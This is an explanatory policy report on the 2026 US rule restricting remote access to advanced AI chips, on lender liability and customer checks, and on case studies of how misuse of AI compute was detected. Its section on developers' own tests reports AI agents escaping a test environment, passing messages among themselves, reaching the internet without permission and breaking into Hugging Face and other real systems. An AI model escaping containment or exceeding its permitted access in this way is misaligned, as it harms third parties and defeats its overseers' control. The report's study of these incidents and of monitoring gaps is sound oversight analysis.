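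Money laundering is hard to recognise, but a bank at least sees the amount, sender and recipient of each payment it handles. A provider of bare-metal servers usually can't tell whether an AI model is writing attack code or answering customers. Making that provider liable for how its servers are used would mostly penalise it for misuse it couldn't have detected, and might lead it to refuse small or unfamiliar customers. A company that hosts the model itself can read the prompts, so it could reasonably bear a stricter duty.

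Liability for failing to check something specific is more promising. A provider can establish who its large customers are, how many chips they rent and roughly where those chips are, and a lender can ask for proof that the provider has done so. Bellon's air pollution result suggests that under such a rule lenders would check only what they could be held liable for.

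## Export controls and customer-identification rules

US export law has contained a duty of this kind since 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive American technology, issued it as an interim final rule. Companies must therefore comply while the bureau takes comments (until 19 January 2027) and decides whether to change it.

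The rule requires chip sellers and foreign data centres to find out who owns the companies that rent advanced chips and how much compute they rent, but not whether the work done on those chips is dangerous. Some proposed customer checks would come closer to covering that, but governments have mostly not adopted them.

### Renting around the chip ban

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company headquartered in China, even to a subsidiary elsewhere. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed this in guidance from May 2026.

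Chinese companies could still rent the chips and use them remotely through data centres in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links these rentals to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the largest importers of AI chips, though it suggests that some of those chips also ended up in China.

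The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), stated that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

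### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to covered companies. A covered company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. (Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The National Law Review counts 22.)

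TPP, or total processing performance, measures a chip's peak speed:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times M \times b$$

Here $M$ is the number of multiply-and-add operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and $b$ is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 manages about 989.5 trillion a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th H100 crosses the threshold. The National Law Review made the same conversion for several products:

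| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a fairly small cluster. At $2.35 per chip-hour, 758 H100s would rent for about $15.6 million a year, and at 40% utilisation they would need more than ten years to do $10^{26}$ operations. The threshold is also less than half of the 26.9 million TPP a year that each customer could have bought without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that the government never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. The threshold may be this low partly because the bureau is worried about Chinese companies running advanced models as well as training them, and running a finished model can take far fewer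 chips.

TPP measures capacity, so the length of a rental doesn't affect it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a week is over the threshold, while one that rents 700 for five years is under it, although the second does far more computing.

It's less clear whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. Katten describes the test as compute supplied to a covered *company*, and WilmerHale as compute supplied to covered *companies*. Under WilmerHale's wording, 100 small Chinese customers with eight H100s each would together cross the threshold. A cautious data-centre operator would add them up, and would therefore need to find out who owns even its small customers.

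### Checks on the customer's customers

Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a neocloud in Norway. To show that it doesn't know of a forbidden use, the server maker has to find out how the neocloud checks its customers and be able to give the bureau that information. The checks have to cover whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control a customer.

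The neocloud will rent 500 H100s to a customer in Singapore that belongs to a Chinese group. The rule covers this customer because its ultimate parent is Chinese, but 500 chips provide only 7.9 million TPP, which is too little to require a licence. The same customer also rents 300 H100s from the neocloud's site in Sweden. If the two sites share workloads and operate as a single pool, the rule treats them as linked data centres, even if only software connects them. The total is then 12.7 million TPP, which requires a licence.

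The remaining 1,500 chips go to a German AI developer with no Chinese owners, but the rule could still cover it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) cites a passage in the rule's preamble that extends it to customers who train AI models for covered companies, help to train such models, or provide models to those companies. The server maker therefore also has reason to ask who the German developer's customers are. Taken literally, the passage could cover a developer that sells chatbot access to one Chinese airline. It is unclear how much of the developer's compute would then count towards the threshold.

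If the neocloud can't or won't provide the information, the bureau presumes that the server maker knows about a forbidden use. The server maker must resolve the doubt before shipping. Under most liability tests, cloud providers are better off not looking, but here a server maker that doesn't ask loses the sale or risks breaking the law.

If the neocloud begins to supply covered companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, the bureau treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, for which the neocloud needs a licence even if it bought them second-hand. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers that ship without a licence must warn recipients of this requirement in writing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) suggests that suppliers may also need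 some way to notice changes of use after delivery, which few hardware sellers would otherwise track.

Nvidia has the most at stake of any supplier. Its Fleet Intelligence service, now compulsory for neoclouds abroad, doesn't show who owns the tenants, so Nvidia or its server partners still have to ask. A supplier could protect itself most simply with a contract term that caps the share of a data centre's capacity Chinese-owned companies may rent. Nvidia can enforce such a cap better than most suppliers, because a neocloud that loses access to Nvidia's next generation of chips has few good alternatives.

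Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because the bureau thinks the risk of diversion there is too high. Recipients with a US parent are exempt from this requirement if the supplier files monthly reports. These recipients are still subject to the data-centre control, so an American company's cloud in Norway follows the same rules as a Norwegian one.

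A chip that stays in a US data centre hasn't been exported, and the National Law Review concludes that the rule, by its terms, doesn't cover it. A provider might therefore need a licence before renting a Chinese company 800 H100s that are in Norway, but not if the chips are in Virginia.

### Existing customers and recommender systems

Data centres that were already supplying covered companies above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one will "face future export restrictions", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This could do more damage than a fine to a neocloud that has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive.

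The bureau will consider applications case by case, with no general presumption of denial. This matters commercially because direct sales of the best chips to Chinese companies do face such a presumption.

There is one exception, for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest content and products, as a video app does when it picks the next clip. The customer's system must do only this, so one that also writes captions or generates images does not qualify. The supplier has to tell the bureau who the customer is, how much compute it gets and what checks the supplier made. Katten noticed that the rule seems to conflict with its preamble, under which data centres serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exception is available before relying on it.

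Unusually, the exception depends on what the chips are computing. A provider of bare-metal servers can't easily check that, so it would mostly have to take the customer's word. Even under this exception, the provider has to establish only whether the system generates new content, which has little to do with whether anyone could get hurt.

### Disputes over authority and past deals

The Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing cloud computing capacity "would not be subject to" the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any commodity, software or technology. Companies built businesses on that advice, which WilmerHale quotes.

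The bureau also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let it control remote access to American technology in the same way as physical exports. The House of Representatives passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but the bill wasn't law when the rule came out. As WilmerHale points out, the bureau's support for the bill apparently rested on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress, but the bureau has now issued the rule without them.

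The bureau has a reasonable answer for part of the rule. Export law has long allowed the bureau to restrict what people do with an item after it leaves the country, and to treat a change in end use as a transfer. When a supplier ships chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a Chinese company, the bureau can say that it is licensing the shipment of a chip, as it always has. The argument is weaker for a data centre whose chips arrived years ago and whose tenants haven't changed, because there the bureau seems to be licensing the service itself. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't identify which existing prohibition a licence for these data centres would lift.

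A court might not settle this soon, because Congress exempted the bureau's export-control work from most of the usual procedures for challenging a federal agency. A company might have to wait until the bureau tried to penalise it and then raise the argument as a defence.

The scope of the 2023 rule is more sharply disputed. It restricted exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, and most companies seem to have read that as covering chips that a Chinese company would own or receive. In the preamble to the new rule, the bureau claims that the phrase always also covered chips for a data centre if a covered company was the buyer, directly or indirectly, or was the main remote user, with more than half of the total compute. The bureau adds that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

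A Malaysian data centre that bought chips in 2024 and rented 60% of its capacity to a Chinese company may have unknowingly been part of a violation for two years. The National Law Review is openly sarcastic about the claim, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about past deployments "contestable", which is quite strong language for a law firm. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything.

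The bureau's reading of the words is possible, since one can buy something "for" somebody who will only use it remotely. But that reading is hard to reconcile with the earlier advice on computing services, and US courts are generally reluctant to let an agency punish a company for breaking a rule that the company couldn't reasonably have understood. The forward-looking parts of the rule look considerably safer from legal challenge than the claim about 2023.

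### What lenders risk

The rule targets suppliers and data centres, but export law can also apply to the people who finance them. General Prohibition Ten of the US export regulations forbids anyone to finance, buy, sell, store, use, transfer, service or otherwise deal with an item if they know that somebody has broken the regulations in connection with it or is about to. The civil penalty can be as much as twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violations are crimes.

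This creates two problems for a lender with a claim on the chips. It can't knowingly pay for the next batch of servers if the borrower plans to use them in a forbidden way. And if the borrower defaults after a known violation, the lender may be forbidden to seize the chips and sell them. It can ask the bureau for permission, but until it gets an answer, it can't sell the chips or rent them out, so its collateral is worth only what it can get from using them in other ways.

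If the bureau's claim about 2023 is right, some chips already pledged to lenders in Southeast Asia arrived in breach of the rules, and lenders who learn of this can no longer treat them as ordinary collateral. The claim may help explain the November pause in loans tied to Chinese firms.

General Prohibition Ten applies only when a party has knowledge of a violation. Jones Day notes that knowledge in export law includes awareness of a high probability of a violation, and the regulations allow authorities to infer this awareness when someone has deliberately avoided the facts. But the presumption against a seller whose customer won't answer questions applies to those who export, re-export or transfer the chips. A bank that only lends money does none of these, so it can still gain something by knowing less. Once it forecloses and starts choosing tenants, the presumption covers it too.

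In October 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance for financial institutions on complying with the export regulations. It recommended that they check customers against the government's lists of restricted companies, ask customers about their own export controls, and review past transactions for warning signs, such as a customer's refusal to give details of end users, intended uses or ownership. A bank that found such signs was to investigate before doing more business with the same parties. The bureau didn't generally expect banks to screen every transaction as it happened, except for certain cross-border payments and the most serious names on the lists.

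The bureau aimed that guidance mainly at banks that process payments for goods, and was particularly worried about electronics reaching Russia. The guidance is an awkward fit for a five-year chip loan, because the lender processes few payments for shipments and most needs to know who is renting the machines in year three.

Katten's November 2026 advice on chip lending recommends that lenders add export-control checks to their underwriting, expand the related promises in their loan agreements, and make breaches a cause of default. Lenders that package data-centre debt into securities should also consider describing the rule in the offering documents. Katten advises data centres to use contracts that forbid use and resale by covered companies and give the data centre the right to audit, suspend and terminate. It also advises them to get statements from customers about what they will use the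 compute for, including model training, and to keep a running total for each customer group across linked sites.

Some of Katten's advice would fill gaps in CoreWeave's May 2026 loan, whose sanctions terms probably don't cover a Chinese tenant. But a lender who followed that advice and otherwise kept terms like those in the loan would want the owner to terminate a forbidden customer, but could also demand repayment if a customer contract ended early. The obvious fix is an exception for terminations that export law requires, with enough time to find a new tenant. If lenders accepted this exception, they could use it as a model for one covering cybercrime, though they have less reason to offer that.

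The monitoring inequality explains why lenders are likely to follow this advice when they have ignored other kinds of misuse. Take the lender with $3.0 billion at stake, and suppose that the chips are abroad. There is a 1% chance each year that the owner supplies covered companies without a licence, and the lender would lose $0.5 billion if the authorities found out first. Tracing the ownership of a few dozen customers costs $0.3 million a year and catches 80% of such cases:

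$$1\% \times 80\% \times \$500 \text{ million} = \$4 \text{ million} > \$0.3 \text{ million}$$

Detecting dangerous work by permitted customers might cost the lender $5 million a year and stop 5% of it. Even if the loss were just as large, the same calculation would give a benefit of only $0.25 million. (All of these figures are invented.) The rule exposes lenders to a loss, and the violations it makes them look for are cheap to detect.

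It does this only for chips abroad. The four data centres behind CoreWeave's March 2026 loan are all in the United States, so those lenders have no new reason to monitor how the compute is used.

### Customer checks for AI risk

Other proposals would have made cloud providers identify customers for broader reasons. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a scheme based on banking practice in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government would set a compute threshold high enough to catch the development of the most advanced models and little else, and would adjust it as technology changed. Providers would check customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would need staff who could interpret the reports, and allies would need similar rules.

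Egan and Heim thought that the scheme would warn governments of sudden advances in AI and close the gap in export controls. They also argued that controlling access to rented compute is more precise than controlling chip sales. A government can't take back a chip once it has left the country, but a cloud provider can limit how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time. They said the scheme wouldn't deal with every risk from AI.

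Their argument about precision has held up well, and the November 2026 rule adopts part of it, but the two thresholds serve different purposes. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, which could train a very large model in a few months, has more than 26 times the compute at which the new rule applies. Egan and Heim wanted to examine a few huge customers of any nationality, while the rule covers many more customers but concerns only who owns them.

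In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. A provider with a good enough programme for deterring abuse could have been exempted from the identity checks.

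The two parts of this proposal rested on different executive orders. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021. The reporting of large training runs came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department hadn't finalised the rule by September 2025. The proposal would have covered American data centres, but the November 2026 rule leaves them out, so neither applies to a foreign customer who rents chips in Virginia.

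California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing Senate Bill 1047, which was mostly about AI developers but would also have regulated companies that operate large computing clusters. If a customer was renting enough compute to train one of the most advanced models, the operator would have had to establish the customer's identity and business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and be able to shut the work down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and the narrower law that California passed a year later left these duties out.

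| Measure | Status | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | In force | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Customers' ownership, headquarters and amount of compute |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Proposal | Providers of compute for the largest models | Identity, amount of compute, signs of high risk |
| Commerce Department rule (January 2024) | Proposed, not finalised by September 2025 | US cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Identity of foreign customers, and some large training runs |
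| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Vetoed | Operators of large clusters | Identity, business purpose, and intention to train an advanced model |

In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security published conditions in the Federal Register for licensing the sale of some advanced chips to China. Buyers must rigorously screen their own users so that forbidden parties can't reach the chips remotely. The bureau is thus relying on Chinese companies to keep out users such as the Chinese military, and it is hard to see how it would check that they do.

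### Privacy, cost and displacement

The privacy objection is strongest against rules without a threshold. The 2024 proposal defined cloud services broadly enough to include free trials, and a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. A student in Ohio would have had to prove where she lived before renting a small server. Criminals could steal these identity records, and governments could demand them. Political dissidents who rent servers abroad have particular reason to worry about government demands.

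A high threshold removes most of this problem, because private individuals don't rent 758 H100s, but commercial confidentiality is still a concern. A neocloud now has to tell its chip supplier something about its customers. Nvidia could learn a good deal about the market from this information, and it invests in some neoclouds and in some of the AI developers that rent from them. The rule requires information about the neocloud's checks and their results, which needn't always include customers' names. An independent auditor could perhaps certify that the checks took place and that no covered company is above the threshold, though the bureau hasn't said whether it would accept that.

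The cost of checking customers also depends on the threshold. Suppose a thorough check of a company's ownership costs $50,000. That is about 0.3% of a year's rent from a customer with 758 H100s, but more than 20 years' rent from a customer who spends $200 a month. The estimates of billions of dollars in 2023 were for a rule covering customers of every size. Some of that cost would return if data centres abroad had to add together what all their small Chinese customers rent. Many would probably refuse small customers with any connection to China, since turning one away costs less than investigating it. A Malaysian start-up with a Chinese co-founder might then struggle to rent chips it is legally allowed to use.

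A better objection is that customers would move to laxer or Chinese clouds. The November rule partly addresses this because its restriction applies to the chip in every foreign country, even when the chip is built into a server made elsewhere. A customer therefore gains nothing by moving from a Norwegian provider to a Kazakh one as long as both need American technology. Some customers will turn to Chinese-made chips instead, and whether that is acceptable depends on how good those chips are and how many China can make.

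Splitting the work across providers is harder to prevent. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and have 7,000 chips without crossing the threshold at any of them. The sites probably don't count as linked unless they share workloads as one pool. This arrangement would be slow for one large training run, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models. Heim and Egan's suggestion that providers share information about customers near a threshold would help, but the rule doesn't require it.

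Front companies are the remaining problem. The rule makes the deception harder, because the front's owners must get past a checker who faces consequences if the check fails. Jones Day's point about high probability also helps, because a newly formed company with no website and an order for 1,000 GPUs ought to raise suspicion. But a data centre that badly needs tenants will be inclined to accept inadequate answers, and the supplier sees only what the data centre passes on.

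### What a permitted customer does

Someone has to apply for a licence if a Chinese hospital group wants 800 H100s in Norway to train a model that reads X-rays, but not if a Norwegian company wants them in the same building to develop hacking agents without safeguards, provided it isn't doing so for a covered company. The data centre could pass every check the rule requires while knowing only who owns the hacking project.

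Small purchases also escape the rule because they fall below its threshold of 12 million TPP. Shenzhen University, which accessed restricted Nvidia chips on AWS through an intermediary, spent far too little to come near it.

Export law does take some account of danger. The bureau justified the rule by citing the risk that advanced AI could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, and it can consider what an applicant will do with the compute when it decides on a licence. Older rules also forbid anyone to export something, or an American to give certain kinds of help, if they know it will support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the bureau warned that these rules could apply to chips used to train AI models for weapons or military-intelligence purposes in China and other embargoed countries. But the rules apply only if a company knows about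 the purpose, and they impose no duty to find out that is comparable to the new duty to check ownership.

There are fair reasons for relying on nationality. An inspector can verify who owns a company, whereas experts disagree about how dangerous a training run is. The checks also have some use outside export control. If one of the neocloud's tenants attacks a hospital, investigators will find a file with the tenant's name and owners, which they might not have found before. And a provider that has built a team to investigate ownership could ask it to investigate customers' purposes too, at a much lower cost than building a new team.

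Recent laws on the dangers of advanced AI mainly bind developers. This is true of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act and the parts of the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models. Depending on the law, a developer of the most advanced models must publish or maintain a plan for managing severe risks, assess its models and report serious incidents to the authorities. A company that only rents out chips isn't the developer of the models its customers train on them, and neither is its lender.

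These laws produce documents that providers and lenders could use. CoreWeave could require its tenants to have the safety plans that the law demands, and its lenders could ask for each incident report, as they receive copies of the customer contracts. Either step would cost almost nothing and wouldn't involve reading anyone's data, but the developer laws don't oblige providers or lenders to take either one.

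## Who detected known misuse of AI compute

Of five well-documented cases of misuse, journalists uncovered two and the victim detected a third. In the other two, the company that noticed was hosting the AI model and could check what users were asking it to do. In none of the five did a company notice the problem first just because it rented out the machines.

This is roughly what one would expect from the incentives and the technical limits. But five cases are a small sample, and the way cases become public skews it.

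### Rented machines and storage

Reuters found a March 2024 tender document showing that Shenzhen University paid 200,000 yuan ($27,996) to use Nvidia A100 and H100 chips on AWS, according to StratNews Global's *Chinese firms access US chips and AI via Amazon cloud*. The university rented the chips because US rules kept suppliers from selling them to China. Verdict identifies Yunda Technology as the intermediary that sold the access. At about $8 per GPU-hour, Data Gravity's figure for early 2024, the money would have rented one eight-GPU server for around 18 days.

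That August, about five months after the tender, Reuters reported that at least 11 Chinese entities had sought restricted American technology or cloud services in the past year. Its journalists found this in public procurement papers. Four of the entities named AWS and used Chinese intermediaries, as VOA reported.

Reuters noted that providing the chips through the cloud didn't violate US regulations, and AWS said it complied with all applicable laws. So this was misuse only in that it got around the purpose of the chip ban, and AWS had no legal duty and little commercial reason to look into it.

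AWS could presumably see an account, a small bill and ordinary GPU use. If the account was in the name of the intermediary, Yunda, AWS would have had to ask Yunda for the names of its customers. A fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stressed in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that the arrangement was discovered only because journalists combed through procurement documents. Public bodies in China publish such documents, but private companies generally don't have to. The journalists who found Shenzhen University this way would therefore have missed a private company that rented the same chips through Yunda.

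Microsoft's dispute with a unit of the Israeli military concerned stored data more than AI chips, but it shows unusually clearly what a hyperscaler can examine when someone accuses one of its customers of misuse.

In May 2025, after press reports and employee complaints, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza or had broken Microsoft's terms. For the review, the company and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli defence ministry did on other companies' clouds.

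On 6 August the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to store phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's terms forbid this use. On 15 August Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, it switched off some of the unit's services.

Microsoft's president, Smith, described the second review in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees. The reviewers read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the customer's files. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

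Microsoft therefore probably had some of this evidence in its records in May. The first review may have missed it because it focused mainly on whether the technology had helped to target or harm people in Gaza, not on where the military kept its recordings. Storage records also show how much data a customer keeps but not what the data is. The storage in the Netherlands looked suspicious only after people outside Microsoft had described what was in it. Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting and said the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access because of its own privacy commitments.

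Microsoft gave up revenue from a government customer when no law required it to, which suggests that providers will sometimes act against a paying customer. But it acted only after the story had become a public embarrassment, and it ended only specified subscriptions, keeping the ministry as a customer.

Microsoft's response may also have come too late to matter much, because the surveillance may have moved to another cloud provider. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF’s access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes the Guardian as reporting that the unit appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

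### Hosted models

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' API keys to make forbidden images with the Azure OpenAI Service, its hosted version of OpenAI's models. An API key is like a password that lets a program use a customer's account. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company's investigators then found that thieves had stolen keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and had built a service that let other people use them. They also found that the service's users had made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

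Identity checks do little to prevent this kind of theft, because the account belongs to a real customer who has passed them. But Microsoft could also see the content. Its software checks prompts and images as they pass through and looks for patterns of abuse in each customer's use. Microsoft normally stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and authorised employees can read those the software flags.

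Microsoft seems to have noticed the forbidden images first and the theft afterwards. (Its account of the discovery doesn't specify what drew its attention to the images, so a customer's query may have played a part.)

The case also shows weaknesses in such monitoring. Microsoft lets approved customers with sensitive data turn abuse monitoring off, and it then stores none of their prompts. Thieves who took a key from one of those customers would have been harder to catch. Microsoft also identified three people who had used the stolen access, apparently without making anything forbidden. It found them later than the others, and content checks alone might never have found them.

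In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people. A court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the group began blaming one another, and some suspected members emailed accusations to Microsoft's lawyers. By the end of February, Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Going public helped the investigation, which is one reason not to settle such cases quietly.

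Microsoft's staff and lawyers spent months on this case. The company had good commercial reasons to do so, because the thieves were using its service without paying, and the images carried a hidden label naming the service as their source. The group also copied the images to a computer in Virginia with an AWS address. Whoever rented that computer would have looked to AWS like any small customer storing images.

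Anthropic's best-known case began in mid-September 2025, when the company detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool. Over the next ten days, it traced an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a few of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

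Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published a report on 13 November, about two months after the first signs of misuse.

Anthropic detected the attackers even though they had disguised the purpose of their requests, but only after they had succeeded against some targets. The company that supplied the chips would have had almost no chance of detecting them, because at the chip level the requests looked like any other inference. Even at its peak, the campaign sent only several requests a second, very little compared with the traffic of a popular AI model. Anthropic could see how the attackers used Claude, but not what they did with other companies' models.

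Even a developer that can read prompts may take weeks to act. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole AI keys from their victims. They used one of the keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key belonged to a legitimate business, so the attacks were mixed in with normal work.

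One of these criminals also rented ten AWS servers to collect exposed passwords on a large scale. The servers were apparently ordinary, and AWS would have seen a small customer downloading many public files. Anthropic could connect the servers to a series of break-ins because the criminal was also using Claude.

### Developers' own tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI hadn't authorised the attack and didn't know about it. The agents were trying to complete a test of their hacking skills and had escaped OpenAI's closed test environment. The main dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's disclosure.

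| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the system that the agents had compromised offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
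| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and stopped an attack by AI agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI realised that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced this publicly |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. Its investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, spread over four and a half days, according to an extract reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). That is an average of one action every 22 seconds. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack by connecting several weak warning signs. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines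 and told the police without knowing whose agents had attacked it.

Hugging Face had the strongest reason of any company involved to look for misuse, because its own systems were under attack, and it had expertise that most victims lack. Even so, the agents moved through its systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alarms so that a serious warning reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that warnings hadn't reliably done so before. A small hospital would probably have taken longer to notice the attack.

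When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' misuse safeguards blocked them because the material looked like an attack. The staff had to use an open-weight model on their own machines instead. False alarms like this are a drawback of monitoring, and this one hindered the victim of a real attack.

OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the order of events from a talk by OpenAI. On 16 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some leaked passwords that its own investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them.

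OpenAI had plenty of information before then. The alarm on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the responders correctly traced it to agents in a hacking test. The chance that monitoring stops misuse, $q$ in the monitoring inequality, is really a product of two chances:

$$q = d \times a$$

where $d$ is the chance that the company detects the misuse and $a$ is the chance that it then acts effectively. If a company detects 90% of problems but acts on only a third of them, $q$ is just 30%, and better detection can hardly raise it. (These numbers are invented.) At OpenAI $a$ seems to have been the problem, at least in June. OpenAI itself conceded that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

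OpenAI responded more firmly when the agents caused trouble for OpenAI itself. It took the compromised system offline after an outage interrupted its work. On 19 July, the day agents broke further into OpenAI's own network, it began the investigation that uncovered the Hugging Face attack. The agents read 956 stored secrets on that network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This pattern is what one would expect from a company that mostly notices its own losses, but it also has an innocent explanation. A company naturally has more alarms on its own systems than on other people's, and by 5 July the evidence of a compromise was also much stronger.

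According to OpenAI's report, its normal safeguards for customers would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched them off for these tests to measure the models' full capabilities. It was therefore monitoring its customers more closely than its most capable unreleased model, and no outsider could make it do otherwise.

Cloud providers played only a minor part in this incident. The agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, and Microsoft probably ran some of that infrastructure, since Willison's account mentions an Azure product for storing passwords. Microsoft could have recorded connections from those machines to the outside world. But a connection to Hugging Face would hardly have looked unusual, because AI developers download files from it all the time, and the agents also sent some of their traffic through other companies' systems.

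One of the companies in between was a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud provider. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that the customer had published a service that let anyone on the internet run code, and that nobody had compromised Modal's platform (quoted in Willison 2026). Modal may well have been right about its platform and still have had no way of noticing the misuse, because the customer's service was working as the customer had set it up.

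The developer has faced the legal consequences so far. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. This gives developers a stronger reason to control their tests, but cloud providers would see little reason to start monitoring their tenants.

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta announced that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's incidents went back to April. Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, at least three months after the earliest ones. The timing suggests that OpenAI's embarrassment led the other companies to check their own records, or at least made it easier for them to disclose their incidents.

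### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the misuser was using | First to notice | How long it took | What the cloud provider could have seen | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University, 2024 | Rented chips | Reuters | About five months from tender to report | An account, probably the intermediary's, with a small bill | Not known |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Rented storage and AI services | The Guardian | 50 days from article to cut-off | The customer's name, bills, emails and amount of storage | Microsoft, for some services |
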